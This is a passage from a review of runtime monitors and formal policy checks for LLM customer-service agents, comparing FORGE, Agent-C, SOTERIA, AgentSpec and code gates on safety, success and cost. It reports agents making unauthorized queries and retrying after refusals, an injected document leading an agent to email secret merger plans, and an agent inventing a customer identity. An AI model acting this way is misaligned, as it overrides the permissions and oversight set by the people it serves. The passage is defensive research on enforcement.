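The 29% is therefore a rate of wrong changes to the database, and an unknown share of those changes broke the policy. The monitor could only prevent mistakes that conflicted with its rules, so the improvement is some evidence that violations fell. It doesn't show how much they fell, or how many of the remaining invalid calls happened because GPT-4o misread facts.

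Task success was about the same with and without the monitor, though slightly higher with it. The monitored agent was also more consistent. From one attempt to four, pass^k fell by 26% with the monitor and by 40% without it. If both agents had started at 50%, for example, they would have ended at 37% and 30%. For a company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times, consistency may matter more than average success on a single attempt.

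### The Policy Compiler

Some norms concern where information came from. A company may forbid an agent to email anyone outside the firm if the message draws on confidential files and a document from a stranger has influenced it. A list of past calls isn't enough to tell whether a message breaks this rule, particularly when several agents pass messages to one another. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor for such rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They first published it in February 2026 as the Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems and renamed it FORGE in a revision that October.

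FORGE keeps a graph of every message, tool call and result, with an arrow from each event to the later events that may depend on it. Before an action runs, FORGE's monitor follows the arrows backward to find everything that could have influenced it. Developers write the rules as if-then statements in the language Datalog, and a program derives all the facts that follow from them. One pair of rules marks a result as tainted if it comes from an untrusted file, and marks any event as tainted if it depends on a tainted one. Another rule denies an external email that is both tainted and based on sensitive data. If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the monitor blocks the action.

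In a small test of this design, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarize an outside document that contained hidden instructions to email secret merger plans to an attacker. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it never sent them under any of the three rule configurations, and it still completed the summary every time.

A second test used a group of GPT-4.1 agents that look for evidence linking drugs to health problems. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labels. They made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials without the monitor and none in 15 trials with it. All their answers were correct in both conditions. The monitor blocked 40 attempts, so the agents had not learned to ask first; they asked for approval after each refusal and then tried again.

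*Before the Tool Call* (2026), a paper on a competing system, repeats the best-known claim about the Policy Compiler, that compliance in customer service rose from 48% to 93%, with zero violations in the monitored runs. If compliance meant conformance, zero violations would make it 100%. A blog post on the February version, *Compiled Policy Enforcement* (2026), adds that pass rates rose by a factor of 1.68 to 2.93, depending on the model. The ratio of 93 to 48 is 1.94, within that range, so the two percentages are probably success rates of some kind. Reading 48% as the share of runs in which a frontier model obeys a policy, as the blog post does, is therefore likely to overstate how often such models break rules.

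The October revision no longer makes this claim in its abstract or summary of results. It reports task success with and without the monitor on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, with four runs per task and the policy always included in the agent's instructions. Averaged over three models, the monitor raised success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 gained most, rising from 63.0% to 77.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 78.5% to 86.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best score without the monitor, fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. GPT-5.2 also became far more consistent, with its pass^4 rising from 34% to 62%, while Gemini's fell from 76% to 68%.

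These scores don't measure violations, but the blocked actions give some idea of how many there would have been. Over four runs, FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of 150 airline model-task pairs and 72 of 342 retail pairs. So models from late 2025 and early 2026, even when given the policy, tried something the rules denied in at least one of four runs on roughly a fifth of tasks. The rate per run can't be higher than that. Nearly all of the airline improvement came from those 33 pairs, where success rose by 31.1 points.

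Some denials look more like corrections of clerical errors than enforcement of norms. For example, the rules stop an agent from submitting an unchanged or incomplete list of items. This may help explain why agents were more successful with a monitor that can only block actions. Some airline rules depend on facts from the conversation, such as why the customer is cancelling or whether they asked to check a bag. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee applies only if the monitor receives accurate facts and intercepts every relevant action.

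### Why do only some studies report zero violations?

A monitor can most easily eliminate violations when the fact it needs is a field in a record and it blocks every call that fails the check. Microsoft tested its own policy software with rules that deny access to the records of customers marked as VIP, high-net-worth or restricted. Authorization violations fell from 8% to 0%. With a defensive prompt instead, they fell only to 6%. Applying these rules required reading a single label, which is much easier than deciding whether a customer's reason for cancelling qualifies for a refund.

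AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez, July 2026) cannot guarantee zero violations, even if its monitor detects every one, because a model can override a block by repeating the call. Allowing overrides helps when the developer doubts the rules, since a mistaken rule then leads to one warning instead of a failed task. It would make little sense for a rule against giving refunds to strangers.

A monitor can also miss a violation that takes place outside the tools. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. The agent, based on GPT-4o, already had a simple defence that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs with this defence alone and in 0.9% when the researchers added FORGE with rules about where each instruction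 came from. FORGE had blocked most of the attacks in that 0.9%, but the benchmark still scored them as successes. The corrected rate was 0.2%. The few remaining attacks worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in this experiment. Adding FORGE also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

| Monitor | Source of the facts | What happens to a failing call | What the study counted | Without → with monitor |
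|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Trace and database | Never runs | Tasks with a broken rule | 7–77% → 0% |
| AgentSpec (rules by Kamath and colleagues) | Agent's actions, without database state | Never runs | Tasks with a broken rule | 62–77% → 14–35% |
| Z3 monitor (Winston and colleagues) | GPT-4o, from the conversation | Never runs | Write calls, apparently against the expected ones | About 50% → 29% |
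| FORGE on AgentDojo (Palumbo and colleagues) | Graph of events | Never runs | Attacks scored as successful | 14.1% → 0.9% |
| Microsoft's policy rules | Label in the customer record | Access denied | Authorization violations | 8% → 0% |
| AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez) | Agent's tool calls | Runs if the model repeats it | Weighted share of rules obeyed | Higher for five of seven models |

The percentages in the last column have different denominators, so the 29% left over in Winston and colleagues' experiment is not comparable with the 14% to 35% left over under AgentSpec. Kamath and colleagues, for example, count a task with ten correct calls and one forbidden call as a complete failure of conformance, while counting individual calls would give an error rate of 9%. The zeros also cover different amounts of policy, since Microsoft's covers one narrow kind of access and Agent-C's covers the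 retail and airline policies as its developers encoded them. Coverage of the same kind of policy can be quite limited even with expert help. The hand-written reference rules in *NOMOS* (2026), a study of monitors for airline and retail agents, encode 16 airline clauses and 11 retail ones, and the study's violation rates leave out any clause that no rule set encodes.

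## What happens after an action is blocked, and what does checking cost?

A blocked call leaves the agent in the middle of its task, often with a customer waiting. Whether the block increases safe success depends on what the agent does next, and the developer pays for every further attempt.

Sah and colleagues, whose formula for safe success appears above, studied this in March 2026 with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They ran each model three times on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks in each of three designs, 2,970 runs in total. In the first design, the model calls tools directly. In the second, the same model fills three roles: a planner suggests the next step, an actor writes the tool call, and a verifier approves or rejects it on general grounds, such as whether the agent has identified the customer. The third adds the company's rules to the verifier's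 prompt.

After a rejection, the actor receives the criticism and proposes another action. It gets three attempts per turn, and if the verifier rejects the third, the system executes it anyway. A separate script checks each run's log for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit approval, and using an identifier that the agent made up or never retrieved.

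According to the paper, the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant proposals, yet safe success never rose much above 5%. Agents seldom recovered after a block, and the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the verifier tax. Each cell below gives the results for no verifier, the general verifier and the policy verifier, in that order.

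| Model and tasks | Task success | Safe success | Thousands of tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 25.3%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.7%, 0.0% | 33, 86, 90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 20.0%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.6% | 32, 82, 83 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 26.0%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 5.3%, 4.7% | 58, 130, 129 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 5.5%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 4.4%, 2.9% | 53, 114, 108 |

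### Did the verifier lower safe success?

Safe success was between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and it was equal or higher with one in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, from 1 to 8 of 150 runs. Task success rose or fell by less than 4 percentage points.

The verifier was also a prompted language model rather than a formal check, so it had no encoded rules and could approve a violation by mistake. The study is relevant to systems like Agent-C and SOTERIA only as evidence of how agents react to a rejection.

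Safe success was so low mainly because the agents invented identifiers. The audit found this violation in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. In one run, a customer who wanted to change a delivery address was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the tool accepted the search, and the agent completed the task with full credit.

That run had no verifier, but the verifier's instructions would probably have led it to approve the search. They required it to approve every tool call that looks up a customer, because the agent uses lookups to establish identity. This also helps explain how nearly every run could contain violations despite a 94% interception rate. With the policy verifier, GPT-OSS-20B apparently had a proposal rejected in only 157 of its 345 retail runs, so the verifier and the audit script were probably counting different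 things.

Sah and colleagues propose a programmed gate that accepts an identifier only if it appeared earlier in the session. The gate would have to check both the customer's messages and the tool results, because even an honest customer's name first appears in conversation. The rule Agent-C applied in the Sofia Li case offers partial protection because it requires any order the agent opens to belong to the customer the agent found.

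### How often did the agents recover?

The paper defines recovery as the share of runs with at least one intervention that end in task success. This counts unsafe completions as recoveries and doesn't measure whether the agent corrected the action the verifier rejected.

The abstract gives recovery rates from 21% for GPT-OSS-20B on simpler tasks down to almost 0% on retail tasks, but these figures cover different kinds of rejection. The 21% is for ordinary policy rejections on airline tasks and is close to the model's overall success rate of 23.3% in the same design. The retail figure is for a much rarer category, which the paper calls safety rejections, and for GPT-OSS-20B it rests on three cases. After ordinary policy rejections, the model completed 17.4% of retail tasks, compared with 21.5% overall.

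A breakdown of all 1,980 runs with a verifier shows the same pattern. Runs without a rejection or a tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time. The rate was 18.7% for runs with rejections only, 13.1% for runs with tool errors only, and 7.7% for runs with both. Harder tasks probably lead to more rejections, so even the small gap of 2.6 points between runs with neither problem and runs with rejections only may overstate the harm of a rejection. Tool errors, such as a call in the wrong format, were associated with a larger drop.

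Automatic acceptance after the third rejection hardly affected the results. It happened in 28 runs, one of which succeeded. In those runs the verifier gave the same reason for all three rejections, so more attempts would probably not have helped. Over 95% of the 2,414 rejection sequences consisted of a single rejection. The actor usually satisfied the verifier on its next attempt and then failed the task for some other reason.

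The agents didn't simply run out of turns, either. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit on retail tasks from 15 turns to 30 increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and limits of up to 80 brought no further improvement. In the main experiment, however, the same model had completed about 21% of retail tasks within 15 turns. Sah and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of runs because the simulated customer varied at random, but chance alone seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference.

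### The stronger reading

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most significant empirical finding in research on enforcement. Their August 2026 review includes "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success) among its principal claims, but with their lowest certainty rating. The data do not support that wording, since safe success never fell.

The review also says that agents invent identifiers to get around a blocked path. That may happen, but the John Doe search is not evidence of it, because nothing could block the agent in that run. The review is right, though, that stopping forbidden actions does not by itself produce finished tasks.

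Dantas and colleagues suggest that blocking might make matters worse because a refusal puts the model in a situation that was rare in its training data. The model is more likely to err there, and each error leads to a less familiar situation. If a model errs with probability ε at each of T steps and the errors don't compound, it makes about εT mistakes. If errors do compound, a known bound for models that learn by imitation allows the total to grow in proportion to εT². With ε = 0.01 and T = 30, the model would make about 0.3 mistakes without compounding, while the bound allows something on the order of 9 with it. No study in the review tests this hypothesis, and the runs with only rejections give it little support, since they succeeded almost as often as the clean runs.

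ProbGuard's warnings also reduced task completion, although the review suggests warnings as a solution because they leave the agent free to choose another action. The 80.4% completion rate that the review gives for ProbGuard's warnings matches the warned agent's completion rate divided by the unwarned agent's.

### What the agent has to work with after a block

Rejecting an action doesn't by itself tell the agent what to do instead. Recovery is easiest when the agent has missed a single step. The drug-safety agents that Palumbo and colleagues tested could always ask their supervisor and try again, and an agent that has skipped the flown-status check can run it.

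In other cases the policy forbids the goal itself, and the agent recovers well by refusing. In one airline run that Sah and colleagues describe, a customer said he had booked a basic-economy ticket ten hours earlier and wanted a full refund. The database showed an older booking. The agent planned the refund anyway, and the verifier rejected it because the ticket was more than 24 hours old and uninsured. The agent then explained the policy, held to it when the customer insisted, and transferred him to a human. The benchmark gave full credit because the correct outcome was to leave the reservation unchanged.

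With open-weight models, Agent-C deletes the forbidden call and has the model generate another. On τ-bench's retail tasks, this more than tripled the safe success of Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of GLM-4-9B. The two studies used different simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that at least some small models can recover from a block.

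SOTERIA (He et al.) gives the agent a flowchart of the remaining steps in the verified plan and shortens it as results arrive. If a lookup shows that a customer booked 26 hours ago, SOTERIA removes the branch for cancelling within 24 hours. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent looks for another branch. If there is none, it relies on its own reasoning and the stated cause of the block.

In its ordinary mode, SOTERIA lets the agent depart from the flowchart as long as it breaks no rule. Its strict mode permits only the steps in the plan, and He and colleagues recommend this mode for high-stakes work. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan covers only the cancellation. The ordinary mode allows the lookup because no rule forbids it, while the strict mode blocks it.

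### How much of the delay comes from the solver?

The extra language-model calls that a check causes usually take far more time than the checker's own computation.

Kamath and colleagues timed Qwen3-32B on their own hardware, averaging over the ordinary retail and airline tasks. A task took 333 seconds without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec (23% more), 480 with Agent-C (44% more) and 494 with the language-model judge DynaGuard. The unguarded agent used 68 gigabytes of graphics memory. Agent-C needed about 2 gigabytes more, and DynaGuard about 14 more.

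AgentSpec evaluates a rule in milliseconds, according to Dantas and colleagues. Even at 10 milliseconds each, it would take 7,600 rule evaluations to account for the extra 76 seconds per task, so nearly all of that time must come from the model's new attempts and the longer conversations that follow a block. Agent-C took 71 seconds longer than AgentSpec, but the totals don't separate Z3's running time from the time spent on further generation.

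In the adversarial tasks, where conversations are shorter, Agent-C averaged 50 seconds, compared with 28 for the unguarded agent and 25 for AgentSpec. These figures show the effect of checking on the time for a whole task, although the review lists Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified" and says that no study measured this effect.

SOTERIA's runtime monitor can compare a proposed call with the rules directly, without a solver, because the trace contains actual values by the time the agent proposes the call. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it, and the slowest steps took about 9 seconds with it and 15 seconds without it. He and colleagues attribute the time saved to early blocks, which prevent long sequences of mistaken actions and repairs.

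Planning takes longer. Each time the customer speaks, SOTERIA writes and verifies a new plan, which took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model, and 4.7 to 8.0 seconds at the 99th percentile. Carrying out the plan added a median of 0.6 to 1.6 seconds per turn. A customer would barely notice the typical delay in a text chat, but eight seconds of silence on the telephone would be awkward. If the planning time includes Dafny's work, as seems likely, Dafny very rarely came near its 10-second limit for each state of the plan.

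Preparing the encoded rules also takes time. He et al. spent a few hours on each of their three benchmarks, mostly reading the policy and checking the rules that a language model had drafted.

### What does SOTERIA cost per task?

The third benchmark in those tests was Toolathlon, which gives the agent long computing and office tasks, each as a single request. He et al. used 43 of these tasks, which involved terminals, files and documents. The table gives the average cost of model calls per task, first for an agent with only the policy in its instructions and then with SOTERIA.

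| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | $0.031 → $0.125 | $0.036 → $0.154 | $0.045 → $0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.020 → $0.134 | $0.031 → $0.132 | $0.212 → $0.037 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.076 → $0.132 | $0.074 → $0.195 | $0.341 → $0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.318 → $0.796 | $0.370 → $0.640 | $0.972 → $0.431 |

Customer service costs 1.7 to 6.7 times as much with SOTERIA, largely because a conversation needs a new plan at every turn. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, SOTERIA lowered the cost with every model.

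Most of the added cost comes from writing a plan. For GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, an unverified plan alone raised the price from $0.031 to $0.102, about three quarters of the increase to $0.125 for the full system with a monitor. Adding verification brought the price to $0.150. These prices cover only model calls, not Dafny's computation, so the extra 4.8 cents came from rewriting rejected plans and from any change in how the agent carried them out. Adding the monitor to the complete planner lowered the price from $0.149 to $0.125. With Gemini, however, it raised the price from $0.120 to $0.134, so a monitor doesn't reliably save money.

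SOTERIA reduces rewriting by using sub-plans, which are procedures written and verified in advance, such as one for cancellations. With them, 48.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed on the first attempt, compared with 23.3% when the model wrote everything itself.

AgentSpec, a monitor without a planner, adds little cost. When He and colleagues tested it with rules translated from their own, on the two customer-service benchmarks and with four models, a task cost between 16% less and 8% more than with the unguarded agent. The 23% increase in time that Kamath and colleagues measured is consistent with this, because their unguarded Qwen3-32B broke rules in more than 60% of tasks, so AgentSpec had far more to block than it did with these newer models.

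A company might care more about the price of each task completed without a violation, which is the price per task divided by safe success. SOTERIA lowered this price from $0.25 to $0.19 for Haiku on airline tasks and from $0.80 to $0.71 for Opus on retail tasks. But it raised the price from $0.61 to $0.90 for Opus on airline tasks and from $0.09 to $0.21 for GPT-5.4-mini.

None of these figures includes the cost of staff who take over when an agent transfers a customer. Without SOTERIA, Opus transferred 23 retail customers to a human in tasks where it should have changed the order itself. A few minutes of an employee's time would cost more than all the model calls in either condition.

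The lower Toolathlon prices also need careful interpretation, because an agent that stops early costs less to run. With SOTERIA, Haiku's raw completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3% and Opus's from 30.2% to 18.6%. The saving is more convincing for Gemini, which completed slightly more tasks with SOTERIA at about a sixth of the price. Without SOTERIA, Gemini wrote files 281 times in the 43 tasks, often without looking at what was already there, compared with 62 times with it.

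### When does a block save money?

A block saves money when it stops a long detour early and the agent's next attempt is acceptable. It costs money when the agent has to try repeatedly, because the model processes the whole conversation again for each attempt. If the conversation is L tokens long and each failed attempt adds d tokens to it, then n attempts require

nL + d · n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. Suppose the conversation has 4,000 tokens and each failure adds 300. Four attempts then require 17,800 input tokens, compared with 4,000 for one. Only 1,800 of those tokens come from the failed attempts themselves, and the rest is repeated reading.

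The runs by Sah and colleagues show the same effect on a larger scale. The designs with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls but used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, because the planner's and verifier's messages lengthened the conversation. Much of this extra computation would remain even if the verifier never rejected anything, since the planner and verifier would still have to run. Token use also rose sharply in the heaviest runs. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the 95th percentile rose from 129,000 tokens to 355,000 with the general verifier.

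With an open-weight model, Agent-C can avoid most of the input reprocessing by deleting only the faulty call instead of prompting the model again. Kamath and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B. On airline tasks, deleting only the call reduced input from 6,522 tokens to 3,885 per run, and output from 899 to 415. Rejected text made up 55% of the output when Agent-C prompted again, compared with about 5% when it deleted only the call.

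The number of permitted attempts also affects how much computation a run uses. If each new attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, which is 1.25 when p is 0.8 and 10 when p is 0.1. The 28 runs in which the verifier returned the same reason three times suggest that attempts are not independent and that a stuck agent tends to stay stuck. A developer could therefore end the loop, or call a human, when the same rule blocks the same action twice.

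It may make sense to allow more retries for rewriting a plan, because Dafny's diagnostic identifies the rule that failed and no tool has run yet. He and colleagues allowed eight retries in their main experiment. They later repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing only three retries to save money and time. Safe success averaged 51%, compared with 60% in the single run with eight retries.

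## How much of the gain comes from the formal check itself?

SOTERIA changes an agent in several ways. The agent writes a plan before acting, Dafny verifies the plan, ready-made sub-plans keep the plan short, and a runtime monitor tests every call. In customer service, SOTERIA also spends more on model calls than an ordinary agent. Any of these differences could raise safe success, but only the verification and the monitor are formal checks.

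The combined effect was large. He et al. tested four models on 207 tasks: the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench and 43 from Toolathlon. They compared SOTERIA with an agent that only had the policy in its instructions and with three guardrails: AgentSpec, a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, set up so that a language model judged each proposed call against the policy. Conformance was 100% with SOTERIA in all 12 pairings of model and benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93% in any of them. Averaged over the pairings, safe success was 46.9% with SOTERIA and 27.5% with whichever baseline did best.

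As with the safety chip, the perfect conformance follows from the design, so the rise in safe success is the result that needs explaining.

### What each part of SOTERIA added

He and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time and tested each version on the airline tasks, using two of the four models. The top row of the table shows the ordinary agent from their main experiment.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
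|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in instructions only | 64% | 34% | 58% | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Dafny's verification raised conformance by 6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 2 for Gemini, and safe success by 2 points and 0 points. The monitor then raised conformance by a further 20 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 42 for Gemini, and safe success by a further 10 and 24 points. Having GPT-5.4-mini write an unchecked plan appeared to help as much as the monitor did.

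Each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points, and each configuration ran only once. When He and colleagues later ran the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agent five times, its safe success had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Most of the steps in the table are therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but Gemini's 24-point gain from the monitor is not.

A plausible reason for the small effect of verification is that the verified plan is only advice in SOTERIA's ordinary mode. With sub-plans, 65 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68 plans passed verification within the eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without sub-plans. Yet without the monitor, the agent still broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks. In most of these cases, it probably had a correct plan and didn't follow it. The ablation doesn't include the strict mode, which would show how much verification helps when the agent has to follow the plan.

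Verification could also add little to a monitor on the airline policy, because all 24 encoded rules concern the call itself or what must have happened before it. A monitor can therefore catch every violation at the moment of the call. Verification has an advantage when a rule requires a later action. Two Toolathlon rules are of this kind, requiring an agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. Dafny can reject a plan that omits this step, but a monitor can't make the agent take it. He et al. report no ablation on Toolathlon, where verification might have contributed more.

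The ablation also added the parts in only one order. No configuration combined the monitor with an unverified plan or used it without a plan. A verified plan might help more once a monitor is present, because it gives a blocked agent a permitted route to follow, but the ablation can't confirm or exclude this.

### Gains that blocking alone cannot explain

SOTERIA's largest gains were with the two Claude models, which the ablation leaves out. A simple bound helps here. A monitor that only blocks forbidden calls has no effect on a run that contains none. Apart from chance, then, it can raise safe success by no more than the share of tasks in which the unguarded agent broke a rule:

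gain in safe success ≤ 1 − conformance without the monitor

The table compares this limit with SOTERIA's gain over the unguarded agent.

| Model | Airline: limit | Airline: gain | Retail: limit | Retail: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36 points | 26 points | 14.0 points | 14.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 points | 34 points | 9.6 points | 11.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 points | 40 points | 11.4 points | 24.5 points |
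| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 points | 36 points | 12.3 points | 43.9 points |

Blocking can add at most one safe completion for each task in which the unguarded agent broke a rule. On the airline tasks, the gain stayed within this limit with every model except Opus, so blocking could in principle account for all of it. On the retail tasks, the gain exceeded the limit with all four models, though only slightly with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini. With Opus, SOTERIA added 50 safe completions, but the unguarded agent had broken a rule in only 14 tasks, so at least 36 must have come from something other than blocking.

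He and colleagues' account of the retail failures suggests that the gain came from planning the tool calls. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange an item from a delivered order. Opus identified the customer, opened the order and looked up the product over 11 tool calls, then transferred the customer to a human. It broke no rule that would explain the failure. Without SOTERIA, Opus called the expected tool in only 57% of the tasks that required a change to the database. With SOTERIA, it did so in all of them, because the plan specified which tool to call and with what inputs.

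The real benefit here is in finishing the job, and an ordinary written checklist might have provided much of it. The closest test of this idea is the unverified plan in the ablation, which He and colleagues tried only with the two cheaper models.

### Four functions in plain code

The part of SOTERIA that brought conformance to 100% is a monitor that only searches the recorded calls, without using a theorem prover. A programmer could write its test for the cancellation rule as a short function. The gain may come from the check being exact and running just before the action.

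*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested nearly this idea with four gates for the airline tasks. Each gate is a Python function that reads the proposed call and the current database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. The others cover baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read. The gates use no solver and no formal logic beyond ordinary programming, but they still count as formal checks.

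With GPT-4o-mini, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over five runs of each task, and the share of tasks the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. In 15 further runs per task with new random seeds, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. With GPT-5.2 at its default reasoning level, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't replicate this, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points.

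FORGE, the Datalog monitor, raised GPT-5.2's success on the same benchmark's airline tasks by 14.5 points. The two experiments used different rules and set-ups, so the gap of about 4 points between the gains is weak evidence about which method is better. The results do suggest that a few well-chosen functions can achieve much of the gain of a more elaborate monitor on this policy.

The gain came mainly from tasks in which a gate rejected something. For GPT-4o-mini, success on the 26 such tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across the settings tested with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, the gated agent solved this task in 16 of 16 runs and the ungated agent in at most 1 of 16, because the gate checks the database, not the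 customer's claims.

Checks written in plain code can also be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared the rejected calls with the benchmark's reference solutions. All 161 rejections by the cancellation gate were right, but 40 of the 42 by the baggage gate blocked a call that the reference solution makes. They credit nearly the whole improvement to the cancellation gate. Their removal test supports this less clearly, since dropping that gate from a five-gate version lowered success by only 2 points, while dropping any of the others raised it.

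The gates did not improve success on retail tasks. Many of the retail tools already block forbidden changes, so a gate repeats an existing check. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a coding error in the gates. The study measures only task success, so it doesn't show how many violations of the whole policy remained.

### Telling the agent or stopping it

When a gate rejects a call, it also sends the agent the reason. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this message may explain part of the recovery. They didn't test whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt, or asking the model to review its own work, would produce the same recovery.

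Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) separated these effects using invented office projects in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* A user gives the agent a list of steps, such as choosing a vendor and obtaining an insurance certificate, with rules about which steps must come first. The user then asks for steps out of order, cancels some, and mentions finished ones again. The agent must carry out each permitted step once and repeat it only if the user explicitly tells it to.

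The researchers kept the model and the projects the same and changed only how the agent learned the state of the work. With the conversation alone, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, completed 38% of projects without an error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and a program that displayed at each turn what applied, for example "already done", raised it to 84%. When the program also refused forbidden actions, the rate rose to 98%. In this setting, accurate information accounted for 46 points of the 60-percentage-point gain, and refusing forbidden actions accounted for the other 14.

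The test's design partly explains the 98% score, because a trivial program that attempts every request would score 99% behind the same gate. The result therefore reflects the gate's correctness more than the agent's ability. The experiment ran without step-by-step reasoning at each turn. When the researchers switched reasoning on, the difference between telling the agent and stopping it was no longer statistically significant.

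Zhang and colleagues also found a limit to enforcement. Their gate raised Qwen3-235B's success on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 39% to 54%, but made no difference for a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy. Another benchmark, PM-Bench, requires the agent to recognize from free text when it is time to do a task. A gate for this benchmark had to rely on a language model's judgement of the text, and enforcing that judgement made the smaller agent do worse than it did with the conversation alone.

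### Were the baselines too weak?

In He and colleagues' experiment, unguarded Opus 4.6 completed 64% of the airline tasks and 53.5% of the retail tasks. Palumbo and colleagues, who tested FORGE, report 78.5% on the airline tasks for the older Opus 4.5 without a monitor, and an average of 86.3% on the retail tasks for their three models. The large difference suggests that He and colleagues' set-up lowered the agents' completion rates.

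Two features of the experiment may explain this result. The researchers set the models to low reasoning effort where that setting existed, and each model played both the agent and the customer. SOTERIA was tested under the same conditions, so the comparison is fair in a narrow sense. But a detailed plan probably helps most when the agent does little reasoning of its own. With high reasoning effort, the unguarded agent might have worked out many of the missing steps.

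The agents also had unequal chances to correct themselves. SOTERIA's planner could revise a rejected plan up to eight times for each part of a task, while none of the baselines had a planner. In customer service, where SOTERIA cost more, no baseline was given a budget to match. The closest comparison on cost is with the agent that had an unverified plan, which cost more than 80% as much as the full system. With GPT-5.4-mini, its safe success rate was 44%, against 60% for the full system. With Gemini, the rates were 32% and 62%. So SOTERIA keeps some of its advantage when spending is similar.

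Running the ordinary agent several times would be a poor way to spend the money. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. An airline can't choose the best of four attempts if nothing shows which one was good, and the agent may already have cancelled the booking. A better equal-cost baseline would add reasoning before each call or a second draft of the plan.

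AgentSpec's low scores need a different explanation. He and colleagues translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the AgentSpec agent still broke a rule in 38% of airline tasks, compared with 42% for the unguarded agent. A monitor that fully enforced the 24 rules would have left no violations. Evidently the translation omitted much of the rules' content, or AgentSpec couldn't express it, as Kamath and colleagues also found. The most useful baseline would have been SOTERIA's own monitor attached to an agent without a plan.

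Where AgentSpec enforced most of the rules, it came close to SOTERIA. The table gives results from He and colleagues' five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, in which SOTERIA had only three planning retries.

| System | Safe success, mean of five runs | 95% confidence interval | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTERIA | 50.8% | 46.3–55.3% | 100% |
| AgentSpec | 48.0% | 45.5–50.5% | 91.2% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 37.6% | 31.7–43.5% | 74.0% |
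| No guardrail | 35.2% | 27.8–42.6% | 65.2% |

The intervals for SOTERIA and AgentSpec overlap, and the gap of 2.8 points is less than two tasks out of 50. In the single run with eight retries, SOTERIA had led AgentSpec by 10 points. Both systems clearly did better than the unguarded agent. For this model, AgentSpec, a lightweight monitor without a planner, gave most of the improvement in safe success, and SOTERIA's clear advantage was in removing the last violations.

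However, the replication covers Gemini, the model with the smallest airline gap. SOTERIA led the best baseline by 26 points with Gemini, 40 with Haiku and 32 with Opus. These figures come from single runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

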